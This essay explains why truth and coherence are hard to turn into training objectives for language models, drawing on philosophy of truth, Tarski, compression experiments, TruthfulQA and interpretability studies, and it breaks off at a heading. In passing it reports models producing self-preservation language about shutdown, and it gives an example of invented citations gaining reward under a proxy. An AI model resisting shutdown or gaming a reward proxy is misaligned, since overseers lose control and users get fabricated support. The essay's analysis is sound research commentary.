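# Why truth and coherence are hard to define as training objectives for AI systems

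## What a training objective must measure, and what "truth" and "coherence" mean

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Much of the output is accurate, but some of it is wrong, and the wrong parts tend to have the same assured tone as the rest. Researchers call it hallucination when a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact.

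Developers train these models to raise or lower a score, so an obvious remedy is to make the score measure truth. Another proposal is to train a model to be coherent, on the theory that true statements fit together and coherence might therefore lead the model to the truth without anyone supplying the right answers. Either way, someone has to write the score as a computation, which requires deciding what "truth" or "coherence" means, and philosophers were arguing about both words long before language models existed.

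### Loss, reward and proxy

Training changes a model's parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers it contains, in small steps to improve a score called the training objective. Engineers call the score a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. The loss for next-word prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next in some existing text. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69; if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Each step shifts the parameters so that similar text would produce a slightly smaller loss. With a reward, the model typically writes a whole answer, then a program or a person scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

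In either form, the objective must assign a number to every output the model might produce, using only what is available during training: existing text, reference answers, a program, a paid rater, or the model's own other outputs. A large training run needs a great many of these numbers, so each must be cheap to produce.

Suppose a model answers a question about a particular road bridge with the sentence "the bridge is safe". A developer could score that sentence in several ways. Next-word loss could compare it with a document about the bridge, but the score would then depend on what the document's author happened to write. An engineer's inspection report could serve as a reference answer, provided that a report exists, the engineer got it right and nothing has corroded since. A structural-analysis program could compute the stresses, but only for the bridge as somebody described it in the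 input file. A human rater could judge the reply, most likely without having seen the bridge. The developer could also ask the model the same question fifty times and count how often it answers "safe". Waiting to see whether the bridge collapses is the only one of these methods that checks the sentence against the bridge itself, but the result would come years too late, and an unsafe bridge may stand for decades. The developer would also have to specify what "safe" means, including under what load, for how long and by which country's building code.

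Each candidate is a proxy, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the thing wanted. Proxies are unavoidable and many are good, but they have a characteristic way of failing, known as Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, when writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Suppose a developer notices that answers with citations are usually more accurate, and starts to reward citations. An invented citation gets the same reward as a real one, so training destroys the correlation between citations and accuracy that existed before.

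This happens even without trickery. Suppose an answer's proxy score is its real quality plus an error, and that the two vary independently from answer to answer, both along a bell curve centred on zero with the same spread. An answer with score S then has an expected quality of S/2. If we pick the best-scoring answer out of ten thousand, on average half of its score is error. This is the mild case, because the errors are random. When a scoring method's errors are systematic, a model can learn the pattern during training and produce more answers that fit it.

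### Four theories of truth

Philosophers have proposed several definitions of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) starts from the three that dominated the early twentieth century: correspondence, coherence and pragmatism.

On the correspondence theory, a belief is true if it corresponds to a fact. In the modern version, a proposition and a fact correspond when they have the same structure and the same constituents in the same places, so "the bridge is safe" is true if the world contains a fact consisting of that bridge and the property of being safe. Most engineers presumably assume something like this. It describes the target well but gives them little to compute with, because a training run has text but usually no facts to compare it with. Some facts can be checked by machine, such as whether a certain piece of code prints 7, which can be tested by running it.

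The coherence theory would suit a computer much better. It says a belief is true if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, so truth is a relation among contents, which a language model has in abundance. But the theory must specify which system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* describes a moderate version, which uses the propositions that people like us will believe on reaching some limit of inquiry, and an extreme version, which uses the propositions that an omniscient being would believe. Neither set is available to train on. The theory is also hard to hold without some form of idealism, the view that the world is in some way constituted by minds and their beliefs. Anyone who thinks a bridge's safety depends on its steel, rather than on beliefs about it, has rejected coherence as an account of what truth *is*. They can still accept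 the weaker claim that coherence is evidence of truth, which is the claim that matters for training.

Pragmatists tie truth to what people do when they inquire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), Charles Sanders Peirce took truth to be the opinion on which all investigators would ultimately agree, William James linked it to usefulness and verification, and John Dewey came to speak of "warranted assertibility" and held that a claim is neither true nor false until inquiry has tested it. This is the easiest of the theories for an engineer to apply, because it suggests procedures, such as running tests, checking proofs, and seeing whether the user got the job done. The standard objection to James is that some falsehoods are useful and some truths are useless. He did add that he meant useful "in the long run and on the whole", but he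 didn't say how long that was. A training run has to end at some point, and it rewards an answer that satisfies the user today even if a bridge designed with that answer fails next winter.

Deflationists think truth has no underlying nature for these theories to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) sets out their view that the schema "⟨p⟩ is true if, and only if, p" captures everything significant about truth. In the entry's example, political history explains why Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, and the physics of the solar system explains why the earth revolves around the sun, but no common explanation makes both true. If that is right, "reward true statements" abbreviates an endless list of instructions: reward "the bridge is safe" if the bridge is safe, reward "Caracas is the capital of Venezuela" if it is, and so on. The word "true"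 spares English speakers from completing the list, as when they say that everything Smith says is true, but a computer would still need the entries. Deflationism allows that a trained model might have an internal signal that happens to track truth across many subjects, but it gives no reason to expect one.

### Tarski's theorem and its limits

Philosophers who reject deflationism still accept the schema itself. The Polish logician Alfred Tarski made it a test of adequacy, Convention T: a definition of truth for a language must imply, for each sentence of that language, that the sentence is true if and only if things are as it states. He also showed how to pass the test. Take a toy language with two basic sentences, "snow is white" and "grass is green", plus the words "or" and "not". Four clauses are enough:

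- "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.
- "Grass is green" is true if and only if grass is green.
- "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true.
- "Not A" is true if and only if A is not true.

The language has infinitely many sentences, and the definition covers them all. It does not say what colour snow is.

Tarski's undefinability theorem rules out defining arithmetic truth within the language of arithmetic, though people sometimes cite Tarski for the broader claim that truth cannot be defined at all. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026), a paper on the limits of computable inductive logic, states the theorem for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Every sentence φ of arithmetic has a code number, written ⌜φ⌝. For any structure M that satisfies the axioms, there is no formula θ(x) in the language of arithmetic such that, for every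 sentence φ of that language, θ(⌜φ⌝) holds in M exactly when φ holds in M.

The proof adapts the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). Suppose such a θ exists. The diagonal lemma, a standard construction, then produces a sentence λ that holds exactly when θ does not hold of λ's code number. But by assumption, θ holds of λ's code number exactly when λ holds. So λ holds exactly when it does not, which is impossible, and therefore no such θ exists.

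Truth can still be defined in many cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, Tarski concluded that a truth definition for a language has to be given in an essentially stronger language. Set theory, for instance, can define truth for arithmetic, but defining truth for set theory takes a stronger language again. Partial definitions are possible within a single language. Azriel Levy showed that for every number n there is a formula of set theory that picks out exactly the true sentences of a class called Σn, and that every sentence of set theory is provably equivalent to one in Σn for some large enough n. Each sentence is therefore covered by some partial definition, though no single formula covers them all. The classes are not closed under negation, which is how Levy avoids the liar paradox. For the elementary theory of the real numbers, Tarski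 found an algorithm that sorts the true sentences from the false ones, and for a language with finitely many sentences he simply listed the true ones.

Probability offers another way round the theorem. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a language which cannot contain its own truth predicate can contain its own "subjective probability" function P. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, presents their paper as a "loophole" in Tarski's result. P describes itself almost exactly, in that if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, P assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. A probabilistic version of the liar paradox uses a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is less than 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, P would assign probability 1 to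 that fact and therefore to G, so P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, the same reasoning would make it 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 1/2, and all that remains of the paradox is an infinitely small uncertainty in P about which side of 1/2 its own value falls on.

The result proves that such a P exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. P also doesn't have to be certain of every arithmetical truth. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves that in one well-known framework, which always interprets arithmetical sentences as being about the ordinary whole numbers, no probability function that is certain of all those truths can be defined in arithmetic, because it would provide the definition of truth that Tarski ruled out. In any case, P represents a system's confidence, so the system could be perfectly consistent about its own probabilities and still be quite wrong about the bridge.

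The bridge example also shows why Tarski's theorem is not the main practical obstacle to a training objective for truth, and why getting around it would help little. "The bridge is safe" doesn't refer to code numbers or to itself, so an engineer could easily write a Tarski-style definition of truth for sentences about bridges. It would include the line "'the bridge is safe' is true if and only if the bridge is safe". Such a definition determines the truth of complicated sentences from the truth of simple ones, but the truth values of the simple ones must come from outside the definition, and a training run lacks them. A definition also doesn't guarantee a procedure for deciding which sentences are true. Set theory can define arithmetical truth, yet no program can decide every sentence of arithmetic.

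### What "coherence" can mean

If truth can't be targeted directly, coherence seems the natural substitute, because a computer can look for it within a body of text. The word has at least four relevant senses, and a text can easily be coherent in one sense but not in another.

People call a text coherent when its sentences follow on from each other, its pronouns have something to refer to, and its topic stays the same. This is fluency, and a fluent paragraph can still contradict itself.

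A set of statements is logically consistent if it contains no contradiction. This is a weak condition, which even unrelated statements can meet, such as "the bridge opened in 1962" and "tea contains caffeine." If ten statements are logically independent, so that the truth or falsity of some never settles that of the rest, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to mark them true or false. All of these are consistent, but only one is correct.

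Probabilistic coherence applies the same idea to degrees of belief, which must follow the laws of probability. Someone who gives 0.9 to "the bridge is safe" and 0.3 to "the bridge is not safe" breaks those laws, because the two numbers must add up to 1. Changing them to 0.9 and 0.1 would restore coherence, but so would changing them to 0.1 and 0.9.

Coherence in the sense of mutual support also requires the statements to make one another more likely. A supports B when P(B | A), the probability of B given A, is greater than P(B), and B then also supports A. For example, "the inspectors found no cracks", "the load test went well" and "the bridge is safe" support one another. Philosophers have proposed several rival measures of how strongly a whole set does so. People usually mean mutual support when they say that the truth hangs together, and from here on "coherence" without qualification has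 this meaning. "The inspectors found cracks", "the load test went badly" and "the bridge is unsafe" are also coherent, and so are the false statements in a carefully forged inspection file.

Decision theorists also call an agent's preferences coherent when they are not circular, but this kind of coherence has no bearing on whether the agent's statements are true.

### Coherence as remedy and as cause

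Confusing these senses can make two sources appear to contradict each other. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *AIs Want to Be Honest*, argues that models tend towards truth because true facts support one another across their training data. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, argue that hallucination comes from coherence.

Their argument concerns the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. A transformer produces each token from the tokens before it, using an attention mechanism that relates each token to others in the context. Next-word training rewards resemblance to human writing, and the later rounds of tuning, they argue, reward complete answers and penalise refusals. Nothing in this process compares the text with the world, so the result is a "coherence engine" that produces fluent text whether or not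 it has a basis for what it says. They imagine a user who asks how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo shaped his philosophy. Aristotle, Galileo, astronomy and philosophy often appear together in the training text, so a model may well give a fluent account of the two men meeting, although they lived nearly two thousand years apart. They concede that current frontier models are less likely to make this mistake, and that the same model often gives the right dates when asked for them directly.

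"Coherence" here means fluency and staying on topic. For Kelly it means fit with the whole of recorded knowledge, and by that standard the Aristotle story is very incoherent. Some of Ackermann and Emanuilov's examples are also inconsistent. In one, the prompt places a flashlight in a drawer and batteries on a shelf, and GPT-4 answers that the flashlight is on the shelf. This answer is fluent but incoherent in every other sense. So it is consistent to think that pressure towards fluent text produces falsehoods and that pressure to fit a large body of knowledge counts against them. Whether next-word training creates enough of that second pressure is a separate, empirical question.

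The paper's evidence is thin for such a general thesis. It consists of seven single completions from GPT-4 and a test of twelve models, with ten trials for each of three prompts about being shut down. When the prompt included a fictional history of reasoning, ten of the twelve models produced more self-preservation language. This suggests that models continue the story a prompt begins, but the test did not measure factual error. The claim that a transformer has no option to abstain is also too strong. "I don't know" is a string of tokens, and a model will write it if training has made it likely. Ackermann and Emanuilov partly concede this when they call for objectives that reward withholding an answer.

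They also define hallucination more broadly than most, as fluent continuation without grounding in the world. But by their own account, the same mechanism produces correct and incorrect answers, so the correct ones would seem to count as hallucinations too. Under the narrower definition, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, which training can at least try to reduce.

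### Truthfulness, honesty and calibration

"Truth" as a goal for a speaker can likewise mean two things, honesty and truthfulness, though Kelly uses "honest" and "true" interchangeably. A speaker is honest if she says what she believes. She is truthful if she says what is true or, on a weaker definition, if she avoids saying what is false. Consider a human inspector who has examined the bridge and believes that it is safe, but has missed a crack inside a weld. If she reports that the bridge is safe, she is honest but her report is false. If she has been bribed to get the bridge closed and reports that it is unsafe, her report is true but she is lying. If she declines to comment, she is truthful only on the weaker definition.

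Calibration is the match between her stated confidence and her record. She is calibrated if 90% of the bridges she calls safe with 90% confidence turn out to be safe, and likewise at other levels of confidence. One bridge isn't enough to tell whether she is calibrated, and calibration alone doesn't make her reports informative. In a region where nine bridges in ten are safe, an inspector who reports "90% likely to be safe" for every bridge, without inspecting any of them, is perfectly calibrated.

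Truthfulness, calibration and honesty require different measurements. Rewarding truthfulness requires knowing the state of the weld, or having a proxy for it. Rewarding calibration requires the same information for a large number of bridges, along with a stated probability for each. Rewarding honesty does not, in principle, require any information about the weld, but it does require access to what the speaker believes. For a language model, it is not settled what a belief would be or how anyone would measure it.

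## Next-word prediction: does it favour true statements?

Next-word training scores a model on how well it predicts existing text. A true sentence therefore has an advantage over a false one only if it is easier to predict, or if knowing it makes other text easier to predict. There are decent arguments that this often happens, but in the most direct experiments so far the advantage was small, and it disappeared when the falsehoods followed a pattern.

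### Kelly's web of facts

Kelly draws an analogy with science, where a new claim in biology has to agree with physics as well as with the rest of biology. The more people know, the more established facts a false claim will contradict. Developers train language models on journals, textbooks and online arguments, and Kelly thinks the resulting network gives extra weight to facts that many sources confirm. Textbooks, maps, novels and passing remarks all agree that London is the capital of England, which strengthens that fact and lets it count for or against others. In Kelly's view, errors fit badly with the rest, so the model settles into truth as a complex system settles into an "attractor", a state it keeps returning to.

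Next-word training could plausibly pull a model towards true statements. A model that treated Leeds as the capital of the UK would make poor predictions in text about Parliament, the Underground and the prime minister's address, and each poor prediction would adjust its parameters in favour of London. The pull should be much weaker for facts with few connections. If a biography gives the wrong birthday for a minor poet, hardly any other sentence depends on the date, so little else in the training text would correct the error.

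Kelly's *AIs Want to Be Honest* claims less than its title suggests. He writes that "the gradient in this system is consensus", so next-word training pulls a model towards a mistake if most sources repeat it. He also says that a bias towards truth was not inevitable, and credits teams of engineers and philosophers with nudging models towards it. He expects extra layers of AI to catch the remaining hallucinations. Most of that work happens after next-word training or outside it.

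His evidence also concerns a finished product, Anthropic's Claude, which describes correct answers as more satisfying and, he says, has difficulty withholding a good answer to a question about biological weapons. But Claude could have learned that description from people, who also call correct answers satisfying. Any difficulty withholding an answer could just as well come from training to be helpful. The essay's claim is a hypothesis, and testing it would require a model whose training text is fully known.

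### Prediction as compression

A more exact version of the argument treats prediction as compression. Any model that predicts text can also compress it, by giving short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones. The ideal code for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, which is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and about 6.6 bits if p is 0.01. The next-word loss is the same quantity apart from the unit, so lowering the loss on a text means finding a shorter encoding of it.

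*Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression*, a 2026 conference paper, describes training as lossy compression, in which a model keeps only the information that helps with its objective. How close a model came to the theoretical limit for this kind of compression helped to predict its results on a wide range of benchmarks. When the objective is next-word prediction, the model keeps whatever information helps to predict text, whether or not that information is true.

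Next-word prediction might favour true statements because true rules are compact. The rules of multiplication fit in a few lines and produce every correct product, whereas a thousand unrelated mistakes have to be stored one by one. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the rules but not the mistakes. Some researchers go further and define coherence as having a short description.

One gap in this argument is that a false rule can be just as compact as a true one. For example, the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c is one letter shorter than the true rule, a(b + c) = ab + ac.

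The objective also rewards a model for predicting the mistakes in its training text. Suppose a corpus gives every problem twice, once with the right solution and once with a wrong one. An ideal compressor uses 1 bit per solution to record whether it is right or wrong. After that, a right answer needs no more bits, because the correct rule determines it. Wrong answers that all follow the same false rule need no more bits either, but a wrong answer picked at random from ten possibilities needs another log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

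Random errors therefore take many bits to encode. But the right answer still appears exactly half the time, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. So a perfect predictor would give the right answer a probability of 0.5 whether or not the errors were random. If next-word training favours true statements more than their frequency in the text would justify, it must be because of how real models fall short of perfect prediction.

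### Right and wrong solutions in equal numbers

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) measured this by training small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems with contradictory solutions. The main corpus has 5,000 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. For example, the correct solution to "expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x" ends in 2x + 15. In the random condition, the mistakes follow no pattern from one problem to the next, and a faulty step in this problem might give 2x + 11. In the coherent condition, all wrong solutions to a given type of problem apply the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

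The usual test of such a model compares the probabilities it assigns to a correct and an incorrect solution. Krestnikov points out that this test is biased when the errors vary. Suppose half the solutions to a problem in the training data are correct and the rest are split equally among ten different errors. A model that only copies these frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and 0.05 to each error. It therefore scores 100% on the test, even though it gives correct and incorrect answers the same total probability.

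He corrects for this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers the error-generating program could have produced. The correct answer's share is then 0.5 / (0.5 + 10 × 0.05), or 50%, which is the right score for a model that favours neither correct nor wrong answers.

When the errors were random, the correct answer's share was 59.0% in the largest models of the main series, which have 86 million parameters. The same models favoured the correct solution in 87.4% of pairwise comparisons, so this usual test makes a modest effect look very large. The correct answer's share was 59.4% with a second corpus, in which each problem comes with either a correct or an incorrect solution.

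The effect vanished when the false answers followed a coherent rule. On the main corpus, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four model sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false answers being slightly shorter, since shorter strings tend to get higher probability.

The results for smaller models are harder to interpret. With random errors on the main corpus, the share was 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters, 31.6% at 12 million and 44.1% at 26 million. This probably doesn't mean that small models favour errors, because a model that hasn't learned the algebra spreads its probability over wrong answers anyway. In a related experiment, Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million parameters only on correct solutions, and they still gave wrong answers about a third of the probability. On the second corpus, models preferred the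 correct answer from 12 million parameters upwards.

Scattered errors do help a model give true answers in one practical way. A model that always outputs its likeliest next token tends to produce the most common answer, and when errors differ from one another, each wrong answer is less common. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems this way, against 35.5% for models trained with a coherent false rule. Consensus works here roughly as Kelly describes, but it depends on people making different mistakes.

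### Errors that a model can predict

Krestnikov had expected compression to explain the difference. If it does, the correct answer should gain more as the false system gets more complicated. He tested this prediction in two experiments, and neither confirmed it.

In one of them, he replaced the single false rule with as many as ten and assigned them to problems at random, so that a model would have to store which rule went with which problem. The success rate in pairwise comparisons climbed to 90%, but the correct answer's share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. In the other, the false rule used 1, 4, 16 or 64 stored constants. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so making the false rule more complex did not raise them.

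The 55.6% result counts against the claim that models never filter out a consistent false rule. It comes from one such rule, for which the correct answer's share was above 50% at every model size. Krestnikov observes that this rule leaves the rest of the derivation correct, but he has no measured explanation beyond that.

In a later experiment, Krestnikov fixed the set of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem on average, and varied only the rule for choosing among them. In the easiest version, the wrong answer was the correct product plus an offset from a table of ten, and the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined the offset. For example, if the table pairs the digit 3 with an offset of 4, then 14 × 23 comes out as 326 instead of 322. Harder versions used the sum of two or three last digits. In the hardest, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem,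 and no model learned to predict it. The models used the newer Qwen3 architecture and had between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters.

| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | Correct answer's share, 474 million parameters | Range over the sizes tested |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% | 54.5–56.8% |
| From all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% | 53.2–56.1% |
| From three digits | 48.8% | 47.6–48.8% |
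| From two digits | 49.2% | 48.6–49.2% |
| From one digit | 43.4% | 43.1–44.7% |
| By one coherent rule | 49.9% | 49.3–50.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.2% | 96.4–99.0% |

The correct answer had an advantage only when the model couldn't predict the error. The figures for a single digit, which are well below 50%, are harder to interpret. The models may have moved towards the false system or just become less confident in the correct answer, and the data Krestnikov saved can't separate the two. The correct answer still held about 65% at 474 million parameters when compared only with the wrong answer used in the corpus.

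Frequency in the training data easily outweighs any preference for true statements. Krestnikov trained models of 3.5 million parameters on different mixes of correct solutions and coherent false ones. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one wrong answer. When 60% of the solutions were false, the false solution won 72% of comparisons, and when 80% were false, it won 90%.

Random errors have less effect. When the corpus contained four different errors for each correct solution, models with 86 million parameters assigned 36% of the probability to the correct answer, well above the 20% that copying frequencies would produce. The errors together still received most of the probability.

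These problems are isolated, whereas Kelly's argument concerns facts that support each other. Krestnikov came closest to testing that argument in a variant that added checks tying a coherent false result to another area of mathematics. Pairwise success rose from 47.2% to 70.9% at 3.5 million parameters and from 51.4% to 60.5% at 86 million, as Kelly would predict. But Krestnikov didn't measure the share here, so part of the gain could come from the bias in the pairwise test. The experiment would be worth repeating with the better measure.

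In another variant he swapped names in Wikipedia paragraphs. When every swap followed one global scheme, the original paragraph won 46% to 49% of comparisons, so next-word prediction favoured truth over consistent falsehood no more in ordinary prose than it had in algebra.

Krestnikov has withdrawn the claims in the paper's first version that the preference grows with the complexity of the false system, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the effect exists at every model size. He now regards compression as the motivation for the work, not a mechanism he has measured, although the word is still in the title.

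The remaining results come from one author and mostly from one family of formal mathematics problems. The models are tiny by current standards, and the largest trained on the equivalent of less than half their corpus. A 413-million-parameter model with an older, GPT-2-style architecture scored only 51.2% against random errors, so the architecture may matter too. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, but his experiments undermine the general argument that prediction must favour truth because truth is compact.

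### Mistakes that people share

Many human misconceptions are more like the coherent false rule than the random errors, because large numbers of people make the same mistake in similar words. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a test built around such misconceptions. It has 817 questions, across 38 categories, that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief.

Lin and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a language model might give a false answer. First, it may not have learned its training text well enough. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, multiplied 1241 by 123 and got 14,812, when the answer is 152,643. Larger models should make fewer errors of this kind, although for some facts there is a statistical lower bound on the rate of hallucination. Second, the training text may make the false answer likely. Lin and colleagues call such an answer an *imitative falsehood*,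 and better prediction should make these more common.

The results fitted this account. The best model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged accuracy, avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant with internet access. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. For example, one question given to four sizes of GPT-3 was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest model's output was only that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless, and the largest model's output was that you will have seven years of bad luck.

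To check whether odd phrasing was the cause, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these changed questions, as they do on most tests.

Those scores probably understate how truthful the models were in everyday use, because Lin and colleagues selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently got right. However, the scoring used the weaker definition of truthfulness, which counts "no comment" as a success. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's.

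The models are now long out of date, and later work found that truthfulness on the test rises again beyond a certain model size. The concept of an imitative falsehood has held up better because it follows from the training objective. If a misconception is the usual continuation of a text, a model lowers its loss by predicting it. Lin and colleagues therefore expected fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples or rewards) to improve truthfulness more than increasing model size would.

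### Telling true from false in order to predict both

Predicting misconceptions well may require a model to keep track of which statements are false. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that a model does this by working out what kind of source wrote a text. Reliable sources tend to resemble one another in style and beliefs, and so do unreliable ones, so knowing which group a text comes from helps a model predict the next word. Joshi and colleagues call what the members of a group share a persona, and they define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in the field accept.

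"Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models" looked for personas in Alpaca, a small open model tuned to follow instructions. The paper applied a simple linear classifier to the model's internal activations while it processed a TruthfulQA question, before it began to answer. The classifier predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of about 65%, which is better than chance but not very reliable.

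They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to four-fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest. The proportion of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74% according to an automatic judge, and from 32% to 58% when the researchers judged the answers. Training on false answers lowered the automatic score to 10%. A model can't learn about the climate by learning that blood type doesn't determine personality, so the training must have changed something more general than individual facts.

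That something could be a truthful persona, but part of the gain may come from a habit of contradicting the question. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Two other results are evidence against the habit explanation. Training on ordinary trivia questions didn't improve truthfulness at all, and truthful fine-tuning also helped on whole categories of TruthfulQA that the researchers had left out of the training.

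For a more controlled test, they trained small transformers on equations from several invented authors. Each operator had two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, and they picked one at random to count as true. In one version, some authors nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. Given a new author who had reliably used the true meanings of three operators, the model trained on this version predicted the true meaning for a fourth.

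In another version, each author was reliable on a different set of operators. The training data still included the true meaning of every operator, but the model predicted a false statement about an operator from the most reliable new author, because the most similar author in the training data had been wrong about that operator. The model generalized truthfulness to new authors only when the reliable authors had enough in common to form a group.

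The model from the first of these versions seemed to compute both answers before choosing one. Classifiers could recover the true answer from its activations at least 92% of the time and the false answer at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author it was imitating. The researchers had assigned the label "true" at random, so swapping the two labels throughout would not have changed what the model learned. It learned to group certain authors together, but nothing in the objective indicated which group to believe.

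*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how such a distinction could arise even without differences in style. The only assumption is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

Their evidence for this assumption comes from a collection of 2,913 news articles in which each event mentioned was labelled for whether it was certainly true or certainly false. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. This support is weaker than it seems, because such labels normally record whether the text presents an event as having happened. The pattern may therefore show that denials and cancellations cluster in some articles, not that some writers make more mistakes.

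The theory is easiest to see in their toy corpus, in which each example has the form "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both capitals are correct, and otherwise both are random picks from a long list. A model that can tell the two kinds of example apart predicts the last word of a true one at no cost. A model that cannot must hedge, which costs an extra −log₂ ρ bits on true examples and about −log₂(1 − ρ) bits on false ones. The average saving from telling them apart is therefore

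−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This saving is 1 bit when half of the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for the models to learn to separate true examples from false ones. With 99% true examples, the models memorised the correct pairs within the first 1,000 batches, and they then predicted the correct second capital even when the first was wrong. After about 7,500 batches, a sharp internal separation appeared between true and false examples. At roughly the same time, the models began to give the correct second capital less probability when the first was wrong.

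Ravfogel and colleagues traced the mechanism in the simplest version of the model. The model retrieves the capital it has memorised for the country and subtracts the one in the text. If the two match, they largely cancel out and leave a small vector. A later step rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies what remains and makes the next prediction more confident. If they don't match, what is left over overwhelms the next prediction and makes it less confident.

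Ravfogel and colleagues don't expect large models to use exactly this mechanism, but they found similar behaviour in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. On simple statements about which languages people speak, a linear classifier on the model's middle and later activations separated true from false with over 95% accuracy. The correct completion of a factual sentence was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. The model apparently used the distinction between true and false to predict that false statements would be followed by more false statements.

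The researchers could partly reverse this. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations for true and false statements, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model ran. This tended to make correct completions more likely, even after false sentences. But to calculate the difference, they needed statements that people had already labelled true or false.

"Truth" also has a narrow meaning in the toy corpus, where it is whatever the training text most often pairs with a given subject. If most of the text gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model trained this way would put "Sydney" on the true side and "Canberra" on the false side.

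## Agreeing witnesses: when coherence makes truth more likely

Kelly's argument about the web of facts depends on the everyday idea that sources that agree are probably right. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis examined this idea in 1946 with the example of several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report might be weak evidence by itself, but a false witness could have told any of a huge number of stories, so it would be a strange coincidence if several of them told the same one. Lewis wrote that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*).

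### Two witnesses and ten suspects

Suppose one of ten people committed a robbery, and all ten are equally likely to have done it. Each witness names the culprit with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks one of the other nine with equal probability. She therefore names any particular innocent person with probability 0.6/9, or 1/15, so she is six times as likely to name Smith if he is guilty as if he is innocent.

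Before any witness testifies, the odds that Smith is guilty are 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1. A witness who names him multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, a probability of 0.4. If a second witness independently names him, the odds rise to 36 to 9, a probability of 0.8. A third independent witness who names him would raise the probability to 0.96. Together, the three make a strong case even though each witness is wrong more often than she is right.

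Lewis noticed that the result depends on how many wrong answers are possible. With a hundred suspects and equally good witnesses, two witnesses who name the same person have a 0.98 probability of being right. With three suspects the probability is only 0.47, because two mistaken witnesses would often name the same innocent person by chance.

The calculation also depends on the second witness judging independently. If she copied the first, she would have named Smith whether or not he was guilty, so her report adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.4. Even a possibility that she copied lowers the probability from 0.8, to 0.66 if the chance is one in ten and to 0.47 if it is one in two.

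Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, argues for understanding independence as *conditional independence*, which means that once we know whether Smith did it, one witness's report gives no further information about what the other will say. The reports are not independent in the simplest sense, and it would be odd to want them to be. After the first witness names Smith, the probability that the second will also name him rises from 0.1 to 0.2, because Smith now looks more likely to be guilty. Copying violates conditional independence, and so does a rumour that both witnesses heard, even if they have never met.

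### BonJour's coherentism

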